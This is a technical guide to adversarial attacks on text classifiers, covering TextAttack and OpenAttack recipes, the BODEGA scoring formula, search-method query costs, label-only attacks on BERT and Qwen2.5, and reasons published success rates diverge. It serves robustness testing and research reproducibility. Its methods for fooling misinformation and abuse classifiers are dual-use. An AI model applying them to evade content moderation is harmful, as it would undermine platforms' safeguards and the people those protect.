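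A prepared alteration needs only one model call per altered text, so it takes much less compute than an attack. But a model that keeps 85% accuracy when a program adds typing errors at random may still lose most of that accuracy to an attacker who tries hundreds of errors and keeps the ones that work. Accuracy under random errors is the more useful measure if the concern is careless typing.

TextAttack's `augment` command can make such alterations without querying a victim model. It is mainly for enlarging training sets, and its output needs the same scrutiny as an attack's. The documentation applies word-vector replacement to "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The results include "What I significant create, I do not understand" and "What I cannot creations, I do not understand", although the recipe requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the old and new words.

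Some tasks have their own tools. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* lists RobustQA for question answering and SeqAttack for named entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Both tools support only English. A general toolkit would need a different goal function for named entity recognition, because the model labels every word instead of giving the text a single label.

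### BODEGA and the scoring of attacks

BODEGA, a 2023 benchmark, compares attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation, for example by identifying propaganda or checking claims. It provides datasets and victim models, and uses OpenAttack to run many of the attacks, so a tester can compare a new attack with older ones on the same texts.

BODEGA's score combines whether the label changed with how close the altered text is to the original. For an original text x and an altered text x′, the score is

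B(x, x′) = C × S × E,

where C is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 if it does not. S is a computed similarity in meaning between 0 and 1, which comes from BLEURT, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings of sentences. E measures similarity in spelling:

E = 1 − (edit distance between x and x′) / (length of the longer text in characters).

The tutorial run with TextFooler changed "a remarkable film by bernard rose" to "a whopping film by bernard rose", and the label changed, so C is 1. "Remarkable" and "whopping" have no letters in common, so the edit distance is 10 (eight substitutions and two deletions). The longer text has 33 characters, which gives E = 1 − 10/33, or 0.70. If S were 0.60 (an invented value), the score would be 1 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. If the label had not changed, the score would have been zero.

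An attack's score is the average over all the texts it tried. An attack that succeeds on 90% of texts, with an average similarity product (S × E) of 0.4 for those texts, scores 0.36. An attack that succeeds on 45% with an average product of 0.8 gets the same score. The first is more dangerous to a platform whose users tolerate clumsy writing, so the success rate should be reported with the score. The spelling term also favours character edits over paraphrases.

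The 2024 edition of CheckThat!, an annual competition on detecting misinformation, had teams attack several classifiers and scored the attacks with BODEGA. The OpenFact team selected attacks from TextAttack and OpenAttack, including BERT-ATTACK, which finds the words that most influence the classifier and replaces them with a masked language model's predictions. The team then modified and combined several methods, and reports that this made the attacks more effective. A classifier's result against a single attack is therefore likely to overstate how well it would withstand an attacker who can switch between several.

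### TCAB and the detection of attacks

Some defenders want to detect attacked texts instead of making the classifier withstand them. *TCAB* provides data for building and testing such detectors. It contains successful attacks on sentiment and abusive-language classifiers, each labelled with the attack that produced it. A detector can learn from this data to distinguish attacked texts from ordinary ones, or to identify the attack.

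TCAB is less suitable for measuring the robustness of a new classifier, because its texts were made to fool other models.

### The state of the libraries in 2026

TextAttack still receives updates, but infrequently. Version 0.3.11 appeared on PyPI in August 2026, while the previous version, 0.3.10, was available by May 2024. The developers still describe the library as "alpha", six years after its first publication.

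The documentation for the new version lists 21 attack recipes, compared with 16 in the original paper. One of the additions, `bad-characters`, inserts invisible characters, changes the order in which characters are stored, or substitutes lookalikes, so a reader may see no difference. Another, `leap`, is a variant of particle swarm optimisation that takes its substitutes from WordNet.

TextAttack can run models from Hugging Face, a large public collection, as well as its own models and any model a tester wraps. Since version 0.3.10, it can also alter a prompt, send each version to a large language model and collect the replies. This feature does not search for a prompt that fools the model, so its results cannot be compared with accuracy under attack.

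TextAttack's installation problems have often come from other packages. Version 0.3.5 fixed the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, after a change in TensorFlow. It also adapted TextAttack to a new release of Flair, which labels parts of speech. The documentation's first advice for such problems is to reinstall TextAttack, which is safer in a virtual environment.

Updates can also change results without any error message:

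- Version 0.2.15 corrected a bug that made TextAttack report too few queries.
- The same version corrected masked-language-model attacks, which had been trying the least probable words first. BAE and BERT-ATTACK both use this transformation.
- Version 0.3.7 reduced the number of queries that greedy search with word importance ranking needs when some words are off limits, as stopwords are in most recipes.
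- It also changed the faster genetic algorithm to match the published description.

Two people can run the same recipe on the same model and get different results because they installed different versions of the library. A report should give the exact version number, and a comparison between models should use the same version for all of them.

OpenAttack dates from 2021, and the packages it relies on have since gone through several major versions. Testers should install it in its own environment and run one of its built-in attacks on a small sample before planning a project around it.

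### Which tool for which job

TextAttack is the safer starting point for testing an English classifier because it had a release in 2026 and lets the tester control each part of the attack.

| Job | Tool |
|---|---|
| Attack an English classifier by changing words or characters | TextAttack |
| Find out which part of an attack makes it succeed | TextAttack |
| Attack a Chinese classifier | OpenAttack or TextAttack |
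| Rewrite whole sentences | OpenAttack |
| Measure the effect of typing errors and other prepared alterations | TextFlint or Robustness Gym |
| Attack a named entity recognition model | SeqAttack |
| Attack a question-answering model | RobustQA |
| Compare attacks on misinformation classifiers | BODEGA |
| Train or test a detector of attacked texts | TCAB |

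## Choosing a search method and a query budget

The search method affects how many adversarial examples an attack finds and how many times it calls the victim model.

### Greedy search and beam search

In each round, greedy search tries every permitted replacement and keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. It ends when the predicted label changes or no permitted replacement remains. For a text of 20 words with 8 substitutes each, the first round takes 20 × 8 = 160 calls to the model. Attacks normally change each word only once, so the second round takes 152 calls and the third takes 144. An attack that succeeds with its third replacement has made 456 calls, and one that replaces all 20 words without succeeding has made 1,680. The maximum for W words with T substitutes each is T × W(W + 1)/2 calls, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this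 maximum.

Greedy search never undoes a replacement. Suppose that replacing "clever" lowers the confidence to 0.60 and replacing "funny" lowers it to 0.65. Greedy search keeps the change to "clever". If some second replacement would have flipped the label after the change to "funny", but none does after the change to "clever", the search now needs at least three replacements, or fails if the constraints don't allow them.

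Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the b best texts after each round. With b = 8, the first round still takes 160 calls because there is only one text to alter, but the next can take 8 × 152 = 1,216. The whole search on the 20-word text can take up to 12,320 calls. Some of these would test the same text again, since changing "clever" and then "funny" gives the same result as the reverse order, and a cache avoids the repeated calls.

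### Ranking the words first

Greedy search with word importance ranking looks for a good order once, at the start, and then tries substitutes for one word at a time. Its cost grows in proportion to the length of the text. There are several ways to compute the ranking:

- **Deletion.** This is TextFooler's ranking. It takes one call per word, which makes at most 180 calls for the whole search on the 20-word text.
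- **Unknown token.** The attack replaces each word with the placeholder that a model uses for words outside its vocabulary. The cost is the same, and the sentence keeps its length.
- **Gradient.** The attack computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to each word's vector and ranks words by the length of that gradient. This takes a single backward pass but requires white-box access.
- **Weighted saliency.** This ranking comes from PWWS. It multiplies the effect of the unknown token by the largest gain that any substitute for the word achieves, because an influential word is of no use to an attacker if it has no effective substitute. The ranking alone takes 180 calls, and the search as a whole takes up to 340.

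The length of a gradient shows how sensitive the model is to a word, but not whether any available substitute would push the model towards a wrong answer. Roth and colleagues add that the method assumes the error changes almost linearly near the text and that all other words stay fixed. They doubt that either assumption usually holds, but gradient-based searches mostly succeed anyway.

### Searching with a population

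The genetic algorithm starts with 60 copies of the text. In each copy, it picks a word at random, tries all the substitutes and keeps the best. If none fools the model, the algorithm breeds a new generation. The best text carries over unchanged. Each of the other 59 comes from two parents, which the algorithm draws at random, favoring high scores. The child takes each word from one parent or the other, and the algorithm then replaces one randomly chosen word with its best substitute. Yoo and colleagues allowed 20 generations.

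Particle swarm optimisation also keeps 60 texts for up to 20 rounds. In each round it considers every one-word alteration of each text, samples one of them, and then mixes the text with the best ones found so far. Because it considers every alteration, it uses far more queries than any other method.

| Search method | Calls at most, in general | 20 words, 8 substitutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random word order | WT | 160 |
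| Ranking by gradient | WT, plus one backward pass | 160 |
| Ranking by deletion or unknown token | W + WT | 180 |
| Ranking by weighted saliency | W + 2WT | 340 |
| Greedy search | T × W(W + 1)/2 | 1,680 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | WT + bT × W(W − 1)/2 | 12,320 |
| Genetic algorithm, 60 texts, 20 generations | about 60 × 20 × T | 9,600 |
| Particle swarm, 60 texts, 20 rounds | about 60 × 20 × WT | 192,000 |

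These maximums exclude the one call for the original text. Most attacks use far fewer calls because they succeed early or because many words have no permitted substitute. Results from the two population methods and the random word order vary by chance, so a tester should repeat those runs to measure the variation.

### The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues

Yoo and colleagues ran all these methods in TextAttack against BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. They used 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 film reviews and 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. They report LSTM results only for the two sets of reviews.

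They repeated each attack in three search spaces, which took substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, HowNet or WordNet. All three required a substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word, left stopwords unchanged and allowed each word to be changed only once. The word-vector space also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words. To compare whole texts, the word-vector and HowNet spaces required a score of at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which matches up the vectors BERT computes for the words of two texts. The WordNet space instead required a similarity of 0.9 from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

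These are the results for BERT on Yelp, with the success rate first and the average number of calls after it:

| Search method | Counter-fitted vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% / 61 | 72.3% / 279 | 53.9% / 118 |
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2% / 55 | 77.6% / 189 | 53.7% / 94 |
| Ranking by unknown token | 33.2% / 187 | 92.3% / 344 | 55.3% / 232 |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% / 189 | 91.9% / 364 | 54.3% / 238 |
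| Ranking by weighted saliency | 35.3% / 259 | 95.1% / 1,300 | 58.2% / 395 |
| Greedy search | 39.5% / 810 | 93.2% / 3,668 | 63.2% / 1,480 |
| Beam search, b = 4 | 42.0% / 2,857 | 95.0% / 10,766 | 65.9% / 5,033 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 42.7% / 5,546 | 95.6% / 19,810 | 67.3% / 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% / 5,098 | 89.3% / 11,015 | 62.1% / 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% / 20,279 | 96.6% / 62,346 | 74.9% / 28,971 |

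With counter-fitted vectors, the best search method beats a random word order by 17 points. Switching from counter-fitted vectors to HowNet adds 54 points for the same greedy search. An attack paper that changes both the search method and the source of substitute words therefore gives little evidence about its search method.

Particle swarm optimisation had the highest success rate in all three columns, but across all the experiments it used 6.3 times as many calls as beam search with b = 8, for an average gain of 1.2 points. That ratio excludes one outlier, BERT on SNLI with counter-fitted vectors, where beam search needed 18 calls and the particle swarm 1,248. With the outlier, the ratio is 10.8. Nearly all of the 1.2 points came from the long Yelp reviews, and the advantage on film reviews and SNLI averages 0.1 points.

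The genetic algorithm made more calls than beam search in 11 of 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, and had a higher success rate in only one.

Text length largely determines whether ranking the words is worthwhile. On Yelp with counter-fitted vectors, ranking by deletion used 189 calls and greedy search used 810. On film reviews the figures were 29 and 35, so ranking saved only 6 calls. On SNLI, greedy search needed only 7 calls, while ranking by deletion needed 22, most of them for the ranking.

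The averages count only successful attacks, which makes the stronger methods look somewhat less query-efficient than they are. A stronger method's average includes difficult texts that take more queries, while a weaker method's average excludes those texts because its attacks on them fail.

The search method also affects how much of the text changes. For BERT on Yelp with counter-fitted vectors, beam search changed 3.2% of the words, ranking by deletion 6.9% and a random order 8.2%. Yoo and colleagues calculated these figures only from texts on which every method succeeded, so the difference can't be due to some methods succeeding on easier texts. Testers who want people to check the altered texts may therefore prefer beam search even when a method that needs fewer queries succeeds nearly as often.

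### Success at a given budget

Yoo and colleagues also plotted success against the number of calls allowed per text, up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, success rose quickly and then levelled off for the methods that rank words. Greedy and beam search started more slowly but overtook them, while the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm lagged behind.

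The 20-word text shows why the order changes. With a budget of 15 calls, ranking by deletion is still scoring the words, while a random word order has already tried every substitute for one word and most of those for another. With 100 calls, ranking by deletion has tried every substitute for the ten most important words, while greedy search is still in its first round. With 1,000 calls, the ranking method has long since tried every substitute for every word, and greedy search has made up to seven replacements, each the best available at the time. Beam search with b = 8 has completed only one round by then and needs several thousand calls before its extra texts can help. One round of the particle swarm can take 9,600 calls.

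The curves match this arithmetic. Random order and gradient ranking did best at the smallest budgets, but at slightly larger ones, ranking by deletion or unknown token did better than random order. SNLI was an exception because its texts have so few permitted substitutes that ranking saved fewer calls than it used. In *TextHacker* (2022), which attacked BERT on long film reviews, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm likewise did poorly up to 2,000 calls and then improved rapidly.

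Comparing two search methods at a single query budget can be misleading, because their success rates may rank in the opposite order at another budget. A small budget can also make a model look robust only because the attack stopped after trying few candidates.

### Which method to use

For texts of a sentence or two, Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search. For anything longer than a few sentences, or when time is short, they recommend ranking the words. Ranking with the unknown token did at least as well as ranking with the gradient in 12 of the 15 combinations they tested, so an attacker without the model's weights loses little. If only the success rate matters, they suggest beam search or particle swarm optimisation. They see little use for weighted saliency, which made more queries than plain greedy search in 8 of the 15 combinations and succeeded 2.5% less often on average.

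Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, questioned whether the benchmark can distinguish search methods. They found that a word has on average only 0.72 neighbours in the word-vector space with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, so most searches have very few substitutes to choose from. On film reviews, an attack that repeatedly picked words and substitutes at random succeeded 17.3% of the time with 15 calls, while ranking by deletion succeeded 17.0% of the time with 30.

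When the researchers removed the constraints, almost every search method worked. Random picking reached a 98.7% success rate with 16 calls to the model, but it changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 9.2% for greedy search. The researchers concluded that the constraints were too strict, and the models too easy to fool, for research on search methods.

Their objection applies best to short texts and counter-fitted vectors, the only setting they tested. (Their random attack could also change a word more than once, while the other methods could not.) On Yelp with HowNet, where there are more words and substitutes to choose from, a random order was still almost 20 points behind deletion-based ranking.

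*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) also compares methods within the same search space, and does so for three spaces. Its attack uses attention weights and a fast way of grouping similar items to avoid unnecessary queries. It made 75% fewer queries on average than earlier attacks, so it is possible to do more with a small budget than the methods in the benchmark do.

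The recommendations have other limits. Yoo and colleagues tested only word replacement, on two kinds of model that were already established in 2020. They did not cap the number of calls in their main results. All their methods need confidence scores, although gradient ranking uses them only to choose substitutes.

### Attacks that see only labels

Many label-only attacks first replace random words until the label changes, which usually leaves the text badly damaged. They then restore original words or find closer substitutes while keeping the label wrong. *LimeAttack* (2023) instead estimates each word's importance with a simple local model of the victim's behaviour. It uses a budget of 100 calls, which it describes as realistic.

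In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared label-only attacks, including the earlier HQA-Attack and their own LBA, with TextFooler, which could see the confidence scores. These are their results for BERT on film reviews of about 20 words.

| Calls allowed | TextFooler's success | Label-only success | Words changed by HQA-Attack | Words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
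| 100 | 51.9% | 93.6% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% | 14.4% | 12.1% |

The label-only attacks have the same success rate because Guo and colleagues started them all with the same random replacements. More calls mainly reduce the number of changed words. TextFooler uses about 20 of its first 50 calls to rank words.

TextFooler rejects texts that drift too far from the original, while the label-only attacks start with almost any text that changes the label, so comparing them doesn't show that attackers do better without confidence scores. Ten volunteers read 50 film reviews from each label-only attack at the 100-call budget and gave the original label to only 62.8% to 70.4% of them. Counting only those texts would reduce the 93.6% to about 59% to 66%.

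Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, allowed 1,000 calls but accepted a text only if at most 10% of its words had changed and its computed similarity to the original was at least 0.9. On short news texts, HQA-Attack succeeded against 32.5% of DistilBERT's correct answers. Guo and colleagues report 87.7% for the same attack against BERT on the same dataset with 300 calls. The models differ, but the stricter limits on accepted texts in *OASIS* probably explain most of the gap, since HQA-Attack changed an average of 14.9% of the words in the comparison by Guo and colleagues.

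The best label-only method also depends on the victim. Chen and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5, a large language model, on short film-review sentences, once with only a prompt and once after fine-tuning. HQA-Attack succeeded on 18.5% of inputs against the prompted model and 37.5% against the fine-tuned one. LimeAttack succeeded on 47.2% and 22.9%, respectively. The prompted model therefore looked more robust than the fine-tuned one under HQA-Attack but less robust under LimeAttack.

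Running several attacks on each text guards against this. Chen and colleagues ran three in sequence within the same 1,000 calls and reached 48.7% against the prompted model and 42.0% against the fine-tuned one, more than any single label-only attack. Their evidence on which attacks to combine is less convincing. On a dataset of Yahoo questions, HQA-Attack alone succeeded 55.8% of the time, but a sequence that began with it succeeded only 49.5% of the time, even though adding attacks after it should not lower the success rate.

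### When every call costs money

Many commercial models charge per call and limit the rate of requests. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* that they may also return only a decision. Suppose a call costs $0.0005 (an invented price) and a tester attacks 1,000 reviews. At the Yelp averages for counter-fitted vectors, ranking by deletion would cost about $95 and the particle swarm about $10,000. Those averages leave out failed attacks, which would probably add to both costs.

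Attacks that use a language model to rewrite the text make far fewer attempts, but the rewriting also costs money. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of two such attacks with GPT-4o in *From Insight to Exploit*. With up to eight rounds of feedback per text, one attack cost $15 per 1,000 texts and the other $70.

A tester can also search for adversarial examples on a cheaper model and send only those to the expensive one. *Adversarial Math Word Problem Generation* (2024) compared this with a direct attack on GPT-4, using 50 problems and their 100 variations. Examples found on a cheaper model achieved a similar success rate with far fewer requests. As with any surrogate attack, the saving depends on how well the examples transfer to the target model.

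A tester doesn't need to choose one budget in advance for attacks that stop at the first success. The tester can set a high cap, record how many calls each successful attack took, and calculate the success rate at every lower budget from that single run. Some label-only attacks keep improving the text after the label has changed. For these, the tester also needs to record the best text so far at each budget of interest, because the text returned at 100 calls may be much worse than the one returned at 1,000.

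## Why published attack results disagree

Researchers have published at least three success rates for TextFooler against BERT on short film reviews. The accuracies Jin and colleagues reported for their own attack imply a success rate of 86.6%. Two papers by Morris and colleagues report higher rates, 88.7% for the reproduction in the TextAttack paper and 91.1% in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*. These differences are small for this field. For other attacks, published and reproduced rates differ by up to 24 points, because attacks with the same name can be run with different thresholds, victim models and texts.

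### One threshold with several meanings

TextFooler's minimum sentence similarity of about 0.841 goes back to a mistake in the original code. Let θ be the angle, in radians, between the vectors of the two texts. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, but according to a comment in TextAttack's recipe, the code that Jin and colleagues released left out the division by π. It set a minimum of 0.5 and so required

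1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which means θ ≤ 0.5.

TextAttack's developers kept this limit on the angle and corrected the formula, which gives a minimum of

1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841.

A researcher who copied the 0.5 threshold but used the correct formula would allow angles of up to 90 degrees, while the original code allowed up to about 29.

BAE inherited the mistake because its authors built on TextFooler's code. They describe their threshold as a cosine similarity of 0.8. TextAttack's developers converted it in the same way, to 1 − 0.2/π, or about 0.936. However, the recipe applies the converted value to the cosine, not to the angular similarity. The same 0.8 can therefore mean three different limits:

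| Reading of BAE's threshold | Largest angle allowed |
|---|---|
| Cosine of at least 0.8, as the authors describe it | 37° |
| 1 − θ of at least 0.8, as in the authors' code according to TextAttack | 11° |
| Cosine of at least 0.936, as in TextAttack's recipe | 21° |

TextAttack's recipe for BERT-Attack requires a cosine similarity of only 0.2, which allows angles of up to 78 degrees and rejects very little. The BERT-Attack team told TextAttack's developers that they had used thresholds of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets such as IMDB (long film reviews) and 0 to 0.2 for datasets such as MNLI (sentence pairs). The developers chose a single value because a tester can't work out the right threshold from the training data.

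BERT-Attack also applied its similarity threshold after the attack had finished, discarding any successful text whose similarity was too low. TextAttack's recipe applies the threshold during the search, so it can reject a candidate and try others. At the same threshold, TextAttack's recipe usually has a higher success rate.

TextAttack's developers learned several of these details by writing to the authors, so the papers alone were evidently not enough to rebuild the attacks.

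### Windows, substitutes and caps

A threshold also depends on how much text the encoder reads. One replaced word is a fifteenth of a 15-word window but only a two-hundredth of a 200-word review, so it usually turns the vector of the whole review much less. These are the settings that Morris and colleagues printed in the TextAttack paper:

| Recipe | Minimum sentence similarity | Text compared | Compared with | Substitutes per word | Cap on changed words |
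|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Angular, 0.841 (29°) | 15-word window | Text before the latest replacement | 50 | None |
| BAE | Cosine, 0.936 (21°) | 15-word window | Original | 50 | None |
| BERT-Attack | Cosine, 0.2 (78°) | Whole text | Original | 48 | 40% |
| TextBugger | Angular, 0.8 (36°) | Whole text | Original | 5, plus character edits | None |
| Genetic algorithm | None; a language model checks the wording | – | – | 8 | 20% |

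The settings in the last two columns can change the size of the search space by many orders of magnitude. In a text of 20 words, the genetic algorithm may replace up to 4 words with 8 substitutes each, which allows about 20 million altered texts before the other constraints apply. BERT-Attack may replace up to 8 words with 48 substitutes each, which allows about 3.6 × 10^18.

BERT-Attack's recipe has since changed. TextAttack's current documentation gives a default of 8 substitutes per word, because the attack was too slow with 48. For the 20-word text, this cuts the number of possible alterations to about 2.3 × 10^12, less than a millionth of the earlier number. Two papers could therefore both describe their attack as "BERT-Attack with default settings" even though the attacks searched very different spaces.

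Results also depend on the library used. OpenAttack's version of BAE uses TextAttack's 0.936 threshold but applies it to the whole text, and it ends the attempt once it has changed slightly more than 20% of the words. On a long review, this makes the sentence check looser than TextAttack's, but the cap on changed words makes the attack stricter. On texts shorter than 15 words, only OpenAttack applies the sentence check. TextAttack lets nouns and verbs replace each other, while OpenAttack rejects a substitute if it changes the part of speech of any word in the text. Neither version is stricter in every respect, so a tester can't correct for the difference by adding or subtracting a few points.

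### Denominators and samples

Even the same attack can produce different success rates if researchers count differently. The 86.6% from the paper by Jin and colleagues would be 74.5% if the denominator were all texts.

The sample adds random variation. For a success rate p measured on n texts, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At an attack success rate of 85%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 7 points for a sample of 100 texts and 2.2 points for 1,000. Two papers that each attack their own random sample of 100 texts could differ by 8 or 9 points by chance.

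### TextAttack's reproduction of published results

Morris and colleagues compared the results of five TextAttack recipes with the published ones. They used 1,000 random texts per dataset, except for IMDB, where they used 100 because some attacks would have needed more than four days for 1,000. The comparison covers 18 published success rates. Nine of the reproduced rates are within three points of the original. These are the other nine:

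| Attack | Victim and dataset | Published | Reproduced | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% | Stricter language-model check |
| BAE | LSTM, IMDB | 73.2% | 88.8% | Victim's word vectors |
| BAE | LSTM, short film reviews | 70.2% | 74.4% | Victim's word vectors |
| BAE | BERT, short film reviews | 48.3% | 61.5% | None |
| BAE | BERT, IMDB | 45.9% | 55.6% | None |
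| DeepWordBug | LSTM, news | 72.5% | 83.4% | None |
| PSO | BERT, SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% | More synonyms |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 85.0% | 100.0% | None |
| TextFooler | BERT, news | 86.7% | 79.5% | None |

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced the genetic attack. The attack's original language model was very slow, so Morris and colleagues ran a later version with a faster one. This version compares each substitute's probability with that of the original word rather than the previous replacement. Morris and colleagues expected this stricter check to lower the success rate, so the 24-point fall is not evidence that the original result was wrong.

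For BAE, the stated cause is how the victim model was trained. The BAE paper gave its LSTM counter-fitted word vectors, which place synonyms close together, so that LSTM should be less sensitive to synonym swaps than TextAttack's, which used ordinary vectors. This can't account for the rises of 13.2 and 9.7 points on BERT, which learns its own word vectors. One possible cause is the sentence threshold, since TextAttack's recipe allows an angle of 21 degrees and BAE's original code apparently allowed only 11. But the recipe measures the angle from the original text, while BAE's code measured it from the text before the latest replacement, and this makes the recipe stricter.

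PSO originally used a separate list of HowNet synonyms for each of three datasets. TextAttack has to work on any dataset, so its developers merged the lists, which gives the attack more words to choose from. Morris and colleagues call this version "slightly more successful". Of the five results that can be compared with published ones, three fit this description and a fourth was already at 100%, but the success rate on SNLI rose by 12.9 points.

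They give no cause for TextFooler's 100% on IMDB. Chance is a poor explanation, even with a small sample. If the true rate were 85% and the model had labelled 90 of the 100 reviews correctly, all 90 attacks would succeed about once in two million runs. A looser constraint would explain the rise on IMDB but not the fall of 7.2 points on news texts. The main reason is probably that each team trained its own BERT models.

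The figures for changed words disagree as well. On SNLI, TextFooler's success rate was almost the same in both papers, but its share of changed words fell from 18.5% to 7.2%. PSO's share fell from 11.7% to 6.2%. Both attacks alter only the second sentence of each pair, and the papers may differ in whether they divide by the words in that sentence or in the whole pair. Changing two words in an 8-word second sentence changes 25% of that sentence, but only 9% of the pair if the first sentence has 14 words.

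### Thresholds that match human judgement

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues used human judgements to set the thresholds of their tightened TextFooler at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. For words, they asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. For sentences, they tried five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had ten people rate each of 100 texts per threshold.

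The 0.98 is not directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.841 because it is a cosine similarity and comes from a different encoder, a BERT model trained to judge sentence similarity.

The attack with the new thresholds and a grammar checker succeeded far less often on all five datasets. The last two columns show its success rate without one of the checks:

| Dataset | TextFooler | Tightened attack | Without the sentence check | Without the word-vector check |
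|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

(The paper also gives the tightened attack's rate on MNLI as 14.3%.)

On IMDB, the attack without the word-vector check did slightly better than TextFooler, even though it kept the 0.98 sentence threshold and the grammar checker. Replacing a few words probably changes the vector of such a long review very little, so a strict sentence threshold alone may do little to preserve the meaning of long texts.

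Morris and colleagues may have taken the first column from the earlier results of Jin and colleagues. Its 86.6% for short film reviews is exactly the figure that follows from the accuracies Jin and colleagues published, while Morris and colleagues got 91.1% elsewhere in their paper. If they did take the column from the earlier results, the two attacks faced different BERT models. This would hardly affect the conclusion, since a fall from 91.1% to 10.6% is even larger.

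The tightened attack's low success rates don't show that BERT is robust to every valid replacement. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen film reviews. TextFooler fooled the model on nine of them, and the tightened attack on one. In one of the nine, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which alters the meaning, so a good constraint should reject it. In another, it changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". Many readers would accept that change, but the tightened attack found no successful attack on this review. The true rate for valid replacements probably lies between the two columns, and finding it requires people to read the texts, as they did for AdvGLUE.

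The problem extends beyond TextFooler. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) evaluated several attack methods with automatic measures and human judges. Most fooled the classifiers, but the texts they produced were often unnatural and did not properly keep the original label.

### Comparisons that change two things at once

Many papers that introduce a search method also change the constraints, and then compare the new attack's success rate with that of an older one. Yoo and colleagues give two examples. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic attack, although TextFooler checks altered texts with a sentence encoder and the genetic attack uses a language model. Yoo and colleagues consider the second case more serious. Zhang and colleagues claim that Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes and accepts the more promising ones more often, is better than the genetic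 attack, but their method lacks the genetic attack's constraints for preserving meaning. Yoo and colleagues couldn't replicate the results and left the method out of their benchmark.

They credit the papers on PWWS and PSO with comparing methods in the same search space, though each included only a few.

For TextFooler and the genetic attack, Morris and colleagues worked out which difference mattered. TextFooler accepts a substitute with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the old word, and the genetic attack requires 0.75. This is easy to miss because TextAttack's recipe for the genetic attack sets a maximum squared distance of 0.5 between the two word vectors. For vectors u and v of length 1,

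|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so a squared distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.75. The two recipes contain the same number, but it means a much stricter limit in one than in the other.

When Morris and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm and TextFooler's search under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often. Under tightened constraints, it succeeded on 12.0% of film reviews and TextFooler's search on 10.6%, a gap small enough to be chance. The genetic algorithm used 4,432 queries per review in that test, compared with 27 for TextFooler's search. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from its looser constraints, not a better search.

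TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing unmodified recipes, because a higher success rate could be due to a better search, a better transformation or a less restrictive search space.

### Whether defaults make results comparable

A library's default settings allow one kind of comparison, between models under the same attack. If two teams run the same recipe from the same version of TextAttack on the same texts, a difference in accuracy under attack comes from their models. This is better than having each team rewrite the attack or choose thresholds that suit its own defence.

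Default settings don't make different attacks comparable, since BAE and BERT-Attack set very different limits on sentence similarity. Defaults also differ between libraries and versions, and they can distort comparisons between models. TextFooler changed more words to fool BERT than to fool a convolutional network, so loose default constraints are likely to produce more spurious failures for the more robust model.

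Papers from 2026 still disagree for these reasons. Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report success rates for HQA-Attack on short news texts that differ by 55 points, probably mainly because Chen and colleagues set stricter limits on changed words and similarity. Applying one set of such limits to every attack allows a better comparison than using each recipe's defaults. A tester who also wants to compare a model with older results can run the default recipe too and report both results.

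### What a report should state

A report should let another tester repeat the attack and recalculate its rates. This list covers the settings discussed so far, filled in for the run in which Morris and colleagues got 91.1% with TextFooler. The attack settings come from TextAttack's recipe. Some entries remain open because the paper, though careful, doesn't specify them.

| Setting | TextFooler against BERT on short film reviews |
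|---|---|
| Library and version | TextAttack, version not stated |
| Goal function | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | Replace a word with one of its 50 nearest neighbours by counter-fitted vectors |
| Words left unchanged | TextFooler's own list of stopwords; no word changed twice |
| Word similarity | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
| Grammar | Same part of speech, but nouns and verbs may replace each other |
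| Sentence similarity | Universal Sentence Encoder, angular similarity of at least 0.841 |
| Text compared | 15-word window, against the text before the latest replacement; no check on shorter texts |
| Cap on changed words | None |
| Search method | Greedy search with word importance ranking, by deletion |
| Query budget | No limit |
| Victim model | BERT-base, fine-tuned on 90% of the film-review dataset |
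| Inputs | 1,000 reviews, available in the authors' code repository |
| Denominator | Reviews that the model first labelled correctly |
| Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack | Not stated |
| Attack success rate | 91.1% |
| Words changed, on average | 18.9% |
| Queries per review, on average | 77.0; not stated whether this includes repeated queries |
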